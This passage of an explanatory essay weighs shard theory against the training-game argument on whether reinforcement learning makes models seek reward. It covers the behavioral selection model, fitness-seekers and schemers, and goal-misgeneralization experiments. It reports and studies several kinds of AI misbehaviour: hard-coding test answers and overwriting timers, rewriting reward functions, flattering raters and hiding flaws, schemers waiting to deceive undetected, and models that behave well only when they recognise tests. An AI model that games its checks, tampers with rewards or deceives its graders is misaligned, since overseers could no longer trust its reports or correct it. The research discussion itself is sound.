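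His point about how reward works still holds, because it doesn't depend on what models know. But he no longer has his main reason for thinking that concern for the task would develop first. If thoughts about the task and thoughts about the grader are both present when the rewards begin, the outcome depends on how often each occurs and how much reward it leads to.

### How much does the starting point matter?

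*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with very small language models, trained from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In one example, a key usually opens a chest. The key fails by chance one time in five, but in some puzzles the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. For the most reliable rules, a player who has seen the key fail twice should switch to the hammer. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining puzzles showed that switch, then rewarded the models for getting out of the room.

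When the switch appeared in one of every 23 such decisions in the games, reinforcement learning usually taught it, at least with small groups of attempts at each puzzle. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training instead reduced the switch's small starting probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. This is good evidence for Turner's premise that rewards can't strengthen what a model never does.

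The other results are less reassuring if the rare behaviour is thinking about the grader. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine rules and 53 learned it for all nine, with only 19 in between. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule during training, and yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Like the model facing the eleventh task, it had learned something general. Rarity also turned out to be relative. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before. A thought that is too rare for a short training run to strengthen may be common enough for a long one. (All of this concerns swapping tools in a puzzle, and nobody has shown that thoughts about graders behave in the same way.)

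Mathematical models suggest something similar. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (July 2026), from the research group Geodesic, describes what happens when two patterns of thought earn exactly the same reward. The one that starts out more common becomes steadily more common relative to the other. That initial advantage can come from pretraining or from luck in the first few samples. The grader sees what the model does but usually not why, so an honest wish to help and a wish to score well can earn the same reward. Geodesic simulated three runs that began with different mixtures of good and bad motives. The runs behaved indistinguishably in training, but only the one that had started with mostly good motives behaved well in new situations.

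A model that starts out mostly honest may still learn to cheat if cheating earns more reward. In another simulation, honest work earned an average reward of 0.8, because the model could solve only 80 per cent of the tasks, while a cheat that always worked earned 1. Models that rarely cheated at the start first learned to work honestly, but switched to the cheat after enough further training.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, adds many tasks to this kind of model. Each attempt either includes reasoning about the grader or doesn't, and an AI can learn to perform perfectly either way. If reasoning about the grader gives some advantage at the start, and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, then more varied training makes it more likely to take over. The rarer it is at first, the more variety is needed. The post acknowledges that its model leaves out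 a lot. For example, the model unrealistically assumes that a skill learned without thinking about the grader doesn't help on attempts that include such thinking. Plenty of useful reasoning also carries over between tasks without being about reward; one reader gave the example of arithmetic.

### Which algorithms does the argument cover?

In September 2023 Turner added a line to *Reward is not the optimization target* to clarify that it addresses "model-free" policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods learn which actions to take in which situations. A model-based method predicts what its actions will lead to, using a model it has learned or been given, and chooses based on those predictions. If it chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, then reward is by design part of how it makes decisions. Turner accepts this for AIXI, an idealised agent defined as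 a reward maximiser. He agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and take control of its reward, but doubts that any real training process leads to something like AIXI.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in online discussions in 2024 that the essay's argument fails even with this restriction, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans, just as evolution, which doesn't plan, produced people who do. Gwern gave the example of two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull left, and if someone swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes it. The same algorithm can also train a network with a memory, which sees its past rewards. If that network has trained through many swaps, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a new swap and then switches without further training, so its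 choices track reward.

The example shows that you can't infer a network's goals from the name of the algorithm that trained it, but it's less clear that the second network wants reward in Turner's sense. Gwern points out that you could replace the network with a one-line rule that keeps pulling the same lever while recent rewards are good and otherwise switches. A network following that rule uses reward as information about the levers. Testing whether it is a reward optimizer would require giving it a way to get the reward signal without pulling the rewarded lever.

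Turner and gwern also disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and uses a network trained on the results of earlier games to judge the positions it reaches. Turner said that the system might therefore be pursuing something that had gone along with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. Gwern replied that enough search corrects the network's mistakes, and that such programs readily give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain. Gwern is clearly right about captures, but in these games the reward is winning. AlphaZero's search covers only positions on the board, not the computer memory that stores its reward, so it never faces the choice in Turner's definition.

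The distinction between model-free and model-based is blurry for language models. Developers train them with model-free algorithms, but gwern considers them model-based even before this training, because pretraining teaches them to imitate people who plan. When a model reasons in words before it acts, its reasoning can be about what the grader would like, but it can equally be about what the user would like. People plan all the time, yet many would refuse to leave their families for a machine that fed them perfectly enjoyable experiences, because their plans are about their families.

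## Does selection for high reward favour models that seek it?

Turner raised this question with Cotra in the comments under her July 2022 post. He asked why strengthening the computations that led to a reward should teach a model to value reward as an end. Cotra repeated that her claim was about behaviour, whatever the motive. She thought training would favour trying to figure out how to get the most reward over strategies like always doing the nice thing. She described the training game as a filter that could let through a model that wants only reward, but also one that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. The remaining question would be which motives are common among the models that get through.

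Her case for the filter starts with what a model like Alex can do. It can write a sonnet or solve a mathematics problem, and it can think just as well about which actions would earn the most reward. Thinking about this raises its reward, so training makes it do so more often, and changes its motives in whatever way most easily produces this thinking.

Turner asked where the pressure to seek reward would come from, since designers wouldn't throw away an impressive AI for missing some reward on one step. Cotra said she meant pressure from gradient descent, not from designers choosing among finished models. Turner also said that an agent with this ability wouldn't use it unless it already wanted reward. Some neuroscientists, he pointed out, know that direct brain stimulation produces more reward but don't use it on themselves. His example shows that people can know how to get reward without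 pursuing it, but it is weaker evidence about a model that has already earned extra reward many times by considering what the grader wants.

### How strong is the pressure?

Another commenter thought the pressure to seek reward would be very weak. A model never gets a better rating by torturing kittens, hurting people or making its overseers predictably unhappy, so training should build simple habits of avoiding these things early on. Those habits would still earn high ratings after the model learned it was in training, so it would gain little from caring about reward itself. Developers could create strong pressure by announcing an "opposite day" and flipping all the rewards, because then only a model that followed the reward would do well. But they have no reason to do this, and the commenter expected good habits and high reward to conflict only through rare accidents.

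Cotra disagreed. She thought a model trained with ordinary human feedback could do slightly better on almost every complex task by thinking about the reward and being a little dishonest, for example by flattering the raters or hiding small flaws.

The commenter found this convincing but wasn't sure what a model would learn from it. The model might pick up each trick as a separate habit, or it might work the tricks out by thinking about the rater. The commenter expected some tricks to eventually require thinking about the rater, but such thinking could still end up as one of many components of the model's motives. Experiments on other kinds of learning gave mixed evidence. Some networks that already classify images accurately don't switch to a better rule, even a simpler one. Others suddenly find the general rule after a long period of extra training, though mostly when the training also penalises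 large connection strengths.

Cotra also conceded that a model with little awareness of its situation would probably be a collection of heuristics, and that it would settle on a particular simple objective only later, if at all. Her description of this early stage is a lot like shard theory's. The remaining disagreement is whether further training replaces the heuristics or just adds to them.

A different reader argued that training might never produce a model that plays the training game. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so a model would have to manipulate people badly before it could manipulate them well. If developers reliably punish clumsy manipulation, each step in that direction lowers the reward, and training undoes it. Someone replied that a model can improve the necessary skills through honest work, such as explaining science to confused users. It could consider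 deceiving people, decide that it would get caught, and wait until it was good enough. This is a fair answer for a model that already plans how to get reward, but the dispute is about whether training produces such a model.

In the appendices to her article, published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra describes evidence that would shift her view. In her example, researchers show that a pretrained model can recognise red, then reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Many results like this, in different areas, would show that training often fails to make a model use an ability it has, even when using it would earn more reward.

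### Evolution as a counterexample

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner replies that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. The selection argument would also imply that people pursue inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on their genes, including through relatives), because evolution selected them for it. Yet people use contraception, and hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible.

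Turner is right about the logic, and Cotra can agree, since she also uses the comparison with evolution to explain why Alex might have motives other than reward. But evolution is a less useful guide to what will probably happen. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied to Turner that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that more selection would make it stronger. He also thought that if one policy scores better than another, there is strong reason to expect gradient descent to find the better one, even though no theorem guarantees it.

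Another weakness of the comparison with evolution is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas a pretrained language model knows about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, as Turner conceded in 2025. Evolution therefore couldn't build a desire for fitness out of concepts our ancestors already had. Few people who know the concept today donate eggs or sperm whenever they can, but evolution has had only a few generations to act on that knowledge.

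Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that the premise "evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness" is a technically incorrect shorthand. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the trait is the thing selected. Another writer applied this to AI by describing reward as a measure of how strongly training updates a model. That description fits shard theory's account of learning well, but it doesn't settle which traits the updates will favour.

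### When reward and the task come apart

Turner replies more specifically that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours reaching the goal and reaching red things exactly as much as getting reward, so an agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that likes red.

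This holds as long as all three lead to the same behaviour. If developers add a room where the goal is blue, the agent that likes red earns less reward. If they add a task like writing sonnets, there is no goal to walk to, so wanting to reach it doesn't help. After enough different tasks, only very general motives still earn high reward on all of them, such as doing what the user asks, pleasing the rater or getting a high score. If the rater also makes mistakes, doing what the user asks no longer earns the most reward.

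Christiano made this objection to Turner. He thought a model would learn to complete tasks instead of seeking reward only if completing tasks and getting reward matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might learn, replied that they might need to match only early on. An agent that had come to care about the task could then deliberately avoid situations where they differ, as Byrnes himself avoids highly addictive drugs.

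Turner gave an example of such avoidance in which an agent has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries, and a blueberry worth 100 is somewhere in a maze. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it care about blueberries, it can stay out of the maze and so prevent that change. A critic replied that existing systems which plan using predicted reward would go and get the blueberry. Language models also have less freedom than Turner's agent, because developers choose their tasks. They could avoid such a reward only by never trying the actions that lead to it.

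Another reader pointed out that avoidance is much easier if the conflicts are rare. An agent can stay away from a situation in which it could seize control of its own reward, but not from situations in which a slightly flattering answer gets a slightly better rating, if nearly every task is like that. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that other features of training can outweigh a small difference in reward. The distinction between rare and common conflicts seems to resolve much of the argument. There is a good case for Turner's claim that an agent needn't end up pressing its own reward button, and for Cotra's claim that flawed ratings will teach models to care about more than the task.

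### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research combined these arguments in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat an AI's decisions as resulting from many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. One of their examples is Turner's rule for grabbing trash in the middle of the view. Training strengthens or weakens a pattern according to the behaviour it causes, so the patterns most likely to survive are those whose behaviour leads to their own survival.

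A pattern has a lot of influence if it makes a large difference to the AI's actions in many contexts. As an illustration, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest removing the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change:

Influence in a context = KL(P_without ‖ P_with)

P_with is the set of probabilities of the AI's actions with the pattern in place, and P_without is the set after the pattern is removed. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if removing the pattern doesn't change the probabilities.

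They call a pattern a motivation, or an "X-seeker", if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to X. The term only summarises behaviour, so the network needn't contain a separate part that represents a wish. X can be as narrow as a closing bracket after every opening bracket.

To compare motivations, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their example is an AI that learns to write code, and whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the main chain looks like this:

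*actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips*

A motivation has "influence in deployment" if it still affects what the AI does once people are using the AI. The paper's method for judging how strongly training favours a motivation is to work out what the motivation would make the AI do, then follow the arrows to see how much that behaviour increases the motivation's influence.

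Whether training favours a desire sometimes depends on what the AI is able to do. Suppose an AI wants a high reward number in the developers' log files. Training favours this desire if the AI can raise the number only by passing the tests. If it can edit the logs, it gets what it wants without receiving any more actual reward, so training doesn't favour the desire.

Three kinds of motivation get the highest possible score in this graph.

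| Motivation | What the AI pursues | Position in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment for its own sake | At influence in deployment, or just before it |
| Schemer | Something that influence would help it get later, such as paperclips | After influence in deployment |
| Mixture of narrow motivations | Passing tests in some tasks, pleasing the reward model in others, and so on | Mostly before reward |

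Reward-seekers are the best-known fitness-seekers, but not the only ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) also describes an AI that cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. In basic reinforcement learning this depends on the return, the sum of the rewards from that point on:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number up to 1, with values below 1 giving later rewards less weight. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task. If γ is 1, every action in the task has the same return, which equals the total reward. An AI that wants a high return for each action behaves exactly like one that wants a high reward for the whole task, so selection can't favour one over the other. Even if the selection argument is right, it doesn't single out reward as what an AI will want.

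The mixture is the closest of the three to shard theory. Some of its motivations may always be present but matter only occasionally, like a wish to pass faulty tests, which makes no difference when all the tests are correct. Others may be active only in certain contexts. The mixture can also include habits and rules that don't aim at any result, such as never cheating when a particular signal is present.

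But shard theory doesn't claim that an AI's values will earn it the highest possible score. A mixture of motivations does that only if each one has just the right strength, and a set of shards could score well below it. How far below depends on how thoroughly developers train the AI.

The motives that developers intend usually don't maximise reward either, since an AI that follows its instructions misses out if it could sometimes earn more by ignoring them. Developers can correct the rewards or change the instructions to allow whatever the grader rewards, which is called inoculation prompting. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that an AI could have mostly the intended motives, plus a few minor ones that make up the missing reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) treats such mixed cases as a serious possibility, including AIs that are partly fitness-seeking and otherwise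 benign.

A flawed reward can also change an AI's beliefs instead of its goals. Suppose an honest AI loses reward because it won't hard-code the answer a faulty test expects. Training might make the AI want to cheat, or it might lead the AI to believe, wrongly, that its developers want the answer hard-coded. In the second case, the AI should stop hard-coding answers if its developers convince it that they don't want this.

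### Why narrow motivations might lose

Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that an AI's motivations will be very piecemeal. When the AI is given a new kind of task, it may have no suitable habit, even though it knows which actions would earn a high reward. Each time this happens, training strengthens motives that work across many tasks, such as fitness-seeking or scheming. They compare this to pretraining, in which a language model learns general patterns because these help it predict far more text than any memorised passage does.

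A reader replied that language models also memorise. They can reproduce some documents from their training data word for word when given the start, and larger models seem to memorise a larger share of their data. A network with plenty of capacity can therefore learn general rules and keep many narrow ones. Likewise, in the worked example of the ten tasks, the general tendency to follow the grader grew fastest, but the separate habits grew too.

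Mallen and Shlegeris themselves raise a stronger counterpoint: developers may use only a handful of reward functions, such as unit tests and one fixed reward model, so one motivation for each could be enough. The number of tasks matters less than the number of different things the AI has to do to score well. For example, wanting to pass the tests may be enough to score well on ten thousand programming problems with unit tests.

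Selection could favour a general wish for reward much more strongly when training uses many kinds of grader. Suppose an AI trains in 1,000 environments, and a motivation gains strength in proportion to the number of environments where it helps. With four kinds of grader, each used equally often, a motivation suited to one kind helps in 250 environments. A general wish for reward helps in all 1,000, so it grows four times as fast. With 500 kinds of grader, each narrow motivation helps in only two environments, and the general one grows 500 times as fast. Narrow motivations might overcome a fourfold disadvantage if they started out much stronger, but a 500-fold disadvantage would be very hard to overcome.

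But a wish to do what the user asks can be just as general as a wish for reward, as in the worked example, so the argument for generality doesn't favour reward in particular. Reward-seeking has an advantage over that wish only when the grading contains mistakes that a model can recognise and exploit.

### What else affects the outcome

Several motivations can earn the highest reward, so Mallen and Shlegeris also consider what makes some of them more likely from the start. They compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on new evidence and on how plausible each possibility was beforehand. A motivation that training strongly favours may still be unlikely if it was implausible to begin with.

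Pretraining is one such influence. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. Developers also write documents describing how a model should behave, which may make the intended motives especially easy for it to adopt. Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation of pretraining text to matter less as reinforcement learning becomes more intensive.

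Simplicity could favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because a network might need fewer connections to represent one goal that works everywhere than dozens of narrow ones. Speed could favour models with narrow goals, because a network can perform only so many steps of computation before it produces each word, and aiming directly to pass the tests takes fewer steps than working out what the grader wants and then deciding to pass the tests.

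Speed also counts against schemers, because they need extra reasoning to remember why they want a high score. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning might fade if training never gives the AI a reason to act on it, leaving a fitness-seeker. But some people expect schemers because a schemer could have any of a vast number of long-term goals. A commenter objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without knowing which ones a neural network tends to learn. The objection seems right, and a similar problem affects the arguments from simplicity and speed, since nobody knows how much weight each deserves. When a reader asked Mallen about recent research on these tendencies, he knew of very little.

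When developers test a model, dislike what they find and train it again, they add another round of selection. A reward-seeker may then no longer be the most likely to survive. It would accept an honest offer of reward for a harmful act, while an AI that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. Repeated testing can therefore remove reward-seekers and leave models that are either well behaved or better at hiding their motives. If developers train too directly on their own tests, a model may also learn to recognise tests and behave well only in them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

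The order of events during training could also matter. An AI that tries a crude cheat early on, gets caught and learns to avoid cheating may never discover a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris find this somewhat plausible. They admit that their approach would be of little use if such accidents largely determined an AI's motives, because one fixed graph can't represent a long history in which each change depends on the last. Shard theorists have more reason to expect the order to matter, because they think an agent's existing values affect which experiences it seeks out, and so which values it develops next.

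Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the behavioral selection model also leaves out reflection. In May 2026 Mallen agreed that this was an important omission and wrote that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of AI motivations. He also expected that once AIs had better memory and communication, they would influence one another's motives while in use, much as human culture does. Selection in training might leave an AI with a mixture of narrow motives, but the AI could later think about how they fit together and adopt goals that no grader had rewarded.

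## What observations would tell the two accounts apart?

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a well-balanced mixture of narrow motives can all earn the highest score in training, so developers can't tell from a high score which of them they have. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe the general problem as models giving the right outputs for the wrong reasons. One of their examples is a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to pursue the coin. Testing it on more levels of the same kind wouldn't have revealed this, because an agent pursuing the coin would also have run right.

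Researchers can tell two motives apart only in a situation where the motives lead to different actions. The model also has to believe the situation is real, since a reward-seeker that recognises a test may act like a model that cares about the task.

### Cheating, tampering and motives

Bad behaviour isn't necessarily more informative than good behaviour. Turner complained in his December 2025 follow-up that people had been using "reward hacking" since 2016 for behaviours with quite different implications.

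Most of what is called reward hacking in language models is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers straight into the code. Both accounts predict this. Cotra's account is that the model works out that the trick will score well, while shard theory's is that past rewards strengthened similar tricks, and the model may only want the tests to pass. A cheat unlike any that training rewarded would be somewhat better evidence for Cotra's account, because a collection of old habits couldn't produce it. One reader of the follow-up thought that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated in this way, but only in certain coding contexts, and doubted that it would short-circuit its own reward if it could.

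Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that computes or stores the reward, for instance by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Cotra expects this from a model that is capable enough to get away with it. Turner expects that ordinary training won't produce models that tamper for the sake of reward, and he cites as support an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never rewrote its reward function. But a model that cares about reward may also leave the mechanism alone if it expects to get caught, or if it never came across an opportunity to tamper in training. Tampering wouldn't prove that a model wants reward either, since the model might only want to stop training from changing it, as Pope suggested.

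The boundary between gaming and tampering is also sometimes unclear. Another reader described a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This is tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera would.

Whether a model chooses an action because it is rewarded depends on its motive, so the action itself can be anything, including honest work. A model might give a user a careful answer only because it expects a rater to like careful answers. Cotra's account requires choosing actions for reward to be the model's general strategy. Shard theory allows it as one influence among many, but Turner denies that it will be the main one. In December 2025 he wrote that nobody had experimental data on this kind of reward optimization except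 in cases that involved tampering, and that nobody knew how to test reliably why a model had taken an action.

### Why the model's own words don't settle it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes they mention reward. Suppose a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward". Turner gives four possible interpretations. The model may be using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from its pretraining text, in which AI systems often talk about reward. It may want reward as a means to some other goal. Or it may value reward for its own sake.

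Turner's 2022 prediction was only about the last of these, but Cotra's argument works with either of the last two. The same sentence could therefore support her argument without contradicting his prediction.

The loose usage is the easiest to rule out. Researchers can give the model a task on which the grader rewards poor work, and make sure the model knows this. If "reward" just means doing well, the model should still do good work. Imitation is harder to distinguish from actual reward seeking, because a model that copies the way fictional AI systems talk about reward may also copy what they do to get it. To distinguish the last two readings, researchers could use honest tests of the kind Carlsmith proposed, in which a harmful act really would earn a high reward.

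A model that never mentions reward may still be acting on its beliefs about the grader. For this reason, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) measures behaviour instead. The researchers train two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents, which imply opposite things about what the grader prefers, and then give both copies the same task. The more each copy's behaviour follows the preferences implied by its own documents, the more reward-seeking the model is. Apollo Research, the safety organisation that ran the study with OpenAI, reports that training one model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 per cent.

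### What each account predicts

The table compares the accounts on five observations. Its second column describes a model that plays the training game, as Cotra expects.

| Observation | Training game | Shard theory | Is shard theory's prediction definite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must choose between reward without the task and the task without reward | It takes the reward if it values reward as an end; a schemer may not | It usually does the task | Yes, for ordinary reinforcement learning |
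| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards something different | Its behaviour follows the new belief in nearly every kind of task | Its behaviour changes where pleasing the grader is one of its values, and little elsewhere | Partly: the theory doesn't say how large the change will be |
| The environment is unfamiliar | It works out what would score best there and does it | It competently pursues whichever of its goals the surroundings activate | No, unless researchers know which cues went with past rewards |
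| The model knows that no grader is present | It stops doing things that only a grader would reward; a schemer may turn to its real goal | It carries on much as before | No: being graded may itself be part of the context that activates a shard |
| The model acts in many different contexts | One aim explains its choices, and they differ only where its beliefs about what will score best differ | Its aims differ between contexts, even when its beliefs about the grader don't | Partly: the theory doesn't say how many aims there will be, or where one gives way to another |

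The choice between reward and task tests Turner's narrow claim directly, but it can fail to detect a schemer. Changing the model's belief about the grader is a better test of Cotra's claim, because any model playing the training game should change its behavior, whatever its ultimate motive. But an honest model might do the same, because it takes the grader's preferences as evidence of what its developers want.

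It's also hard to arrange for no grader to be present. Some readers of Turner's follow-up discussed what a pure reward optimizer would do once people were using it and the reward signal was gone. One suggested that it might become confused and behave incoherently, which would be easy to notice. Another replied that developers may well keep training models while people use them, so there would still be a reward.

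Shard theory's prediction for unfamiliar environments is loose, and Turner has acknowledged that the theory can't yet make precise predictions. He did offer an informal one about an agent trained in mazes where it starts on the left and the exit is a red object somewhere on the right. Turner expects the agent to learn two influences, one toward the right and one toward red things. In a new maze it would go to a red object if it saw one and otherwise head right, and it would do both competently. An agent that only searched for the exit wouldn't show this pattern.

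### Turner's two forecasts

Turner also published two forecasts in December 2025, with criteria for deciding whether they had come true. The first concerns whether anyone will show that ordinary reinforcement learning has produced a reward optimizer. It resolves "yes" if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system that meets three conditions:

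- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, the system chooses the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse task contexts.
- This behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning. It doesn't count if developers told the system to maximise reward or trained it on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task isn't enough.

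The second forecast resolves "yes" only if the first does and there is evidence that the system didn't learn the behaviour from stories about AI. Researchers could provide this evidence by replicating the result in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, or by removing the stereotype of the badly behaved AI from a model and finding that the behaviour persists. A credible analysis that traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also count. Turner predicts "no" on the first forecast, and therefore on the second.

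These criteria are demanding, but they suit the claim Turner made in 2022. A "yes" on the first would refute his prediction, but a "no" would be much weaker evidence against Cotra's. Alex, the model in her scenario, might behave perfectly for years because it would be caught if it tampered, and during that time it would never meet the third condition. The answer would also be "no" for a model that chose reward 60 per cent of the time, though that rate would still concern most developers.

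The third condition may be easier to meet than it looks. Cotra's everyday examples include models that hide flaws from human raters, who help assign the reward. If hiding flaws counts as "deceiving the reward-assigning process", then mainly the first condition separates reward optimizers from ordinary cheats.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The first relevant experiments predate the dispute. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the coin-collecting agent that Højmark and colleagues mention. In the game, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

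Langosco and colleagues wanted to distinguish this from mere incompetence. Their definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some goal, and the other is a mixture of "devices" that follow fixed rules without one. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The researchers could calculate both sides of the comparison in a small grid world. A policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching what the agent did.

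They also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall that the coin had always stood beside. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent kept going right. It did so even though the network's second output, the critic, which estimated future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. This illustrates Turner's point that predicting reward and pursuing it are different things, although the training algorithm uses the critic only to calculate updates, so the agent had no particular reason to follow it.

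In another game, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of a related game, describes an agent that had to collect blue, green and red keys in that order to reach a gem. When all the barriers were removed, it could have walked straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time.

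All this fits shard theory's claim that agents come to value things that went along with reward. It also fits the selection argument, because these motives weakened when acting on them started to reduce reward in training. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent seek it anywhere. A maze-solving agent, however, kept using the goal's usual location as a guide until the goal had appeared across quite a large area in training.

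### The mouse in the maze

Turner's group chose one of those maze-solving networks for the first close test of shard theory, the study that Pope described on AXRP. The network controls a mouse and takes a small image of the whole maze as input. It has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. Langosco's team had trained it on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. It learned to reach the cheese nearly every time.

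Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, put the cheese anywhere in the maze and looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divided. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse's goal therefore depended partly on its surroundings. In one maze it made a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner, and in another it ignored cheese two squares from where it started.

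The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese matters most for shard theory. An agent that gave fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and preferred to get things sooner, would care how many steps away the cheese was but not how close it looked. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, on the basis of shard theory. Mini and colleagues report finding it, but it is the weakest of the three effects. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, the team's statistical model predicted just as well without the straight-line distance.

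The researchers then looked inside the network, where the activity about halfway through forms 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16 numbers. Eleven of the channels visibly track the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent if the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value often drew the mouse toward the matching part of the maze. This worked less well far from the usual route to the top right, and moving the real cheese always worked better, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers didn't find.

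They also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. If the vector represented a desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly, but adding it had almost no effect. The subtraction often seems to have stopped the network from detecting the cheese. One reader made a similar objection about the tracking channels, which might encode where the cheese is rather than any motivation to get it. The experiments show that the network uses information about the cheese's location, but they don't isolate a shard.

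### Who predicted what?

Before publishing these results, Turner invited readers to guess them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a forum post under his username, TurnTrout. He asked them to divide their confidence between three possibilities: that the network planned toward a single objective, that it had several goals which different contexts activated, or that it was doing something weirder than either. Three readers gave the single objective 0.5, 10 and 10 per cent, while a fourth gave it 80 per cent. Several expected something weirder, and the results gave them some support, because in some mazes the mouse settled in a place that was neither the cheese nor the corner.

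Some readers predicted the main behaviour almost exactly. One wrote that the mouse would go to the top right unless it came within about five squares of the cheese, though this reader had discussed the results with the team and may have picked up hints. Another, who mentioned no such conversation, also expected the mouse to go for the cheese within some distance and otherwise head for the corner. Shard theory correctly predicted context-dependent goals, but so did people who weren't using it, so the result supports the theory less than a surprising prediction would have.

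Another reader thought the mixture of goals came from narrow training, and that a better-trained agent would seek only cheese. Turner replied that even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a fifteen-by-fifteen area, which covers many mazes entirely, sometimes went to the corner. The agents did reach the cheese more often as the area grew, so the reader was roughly right about the trend.

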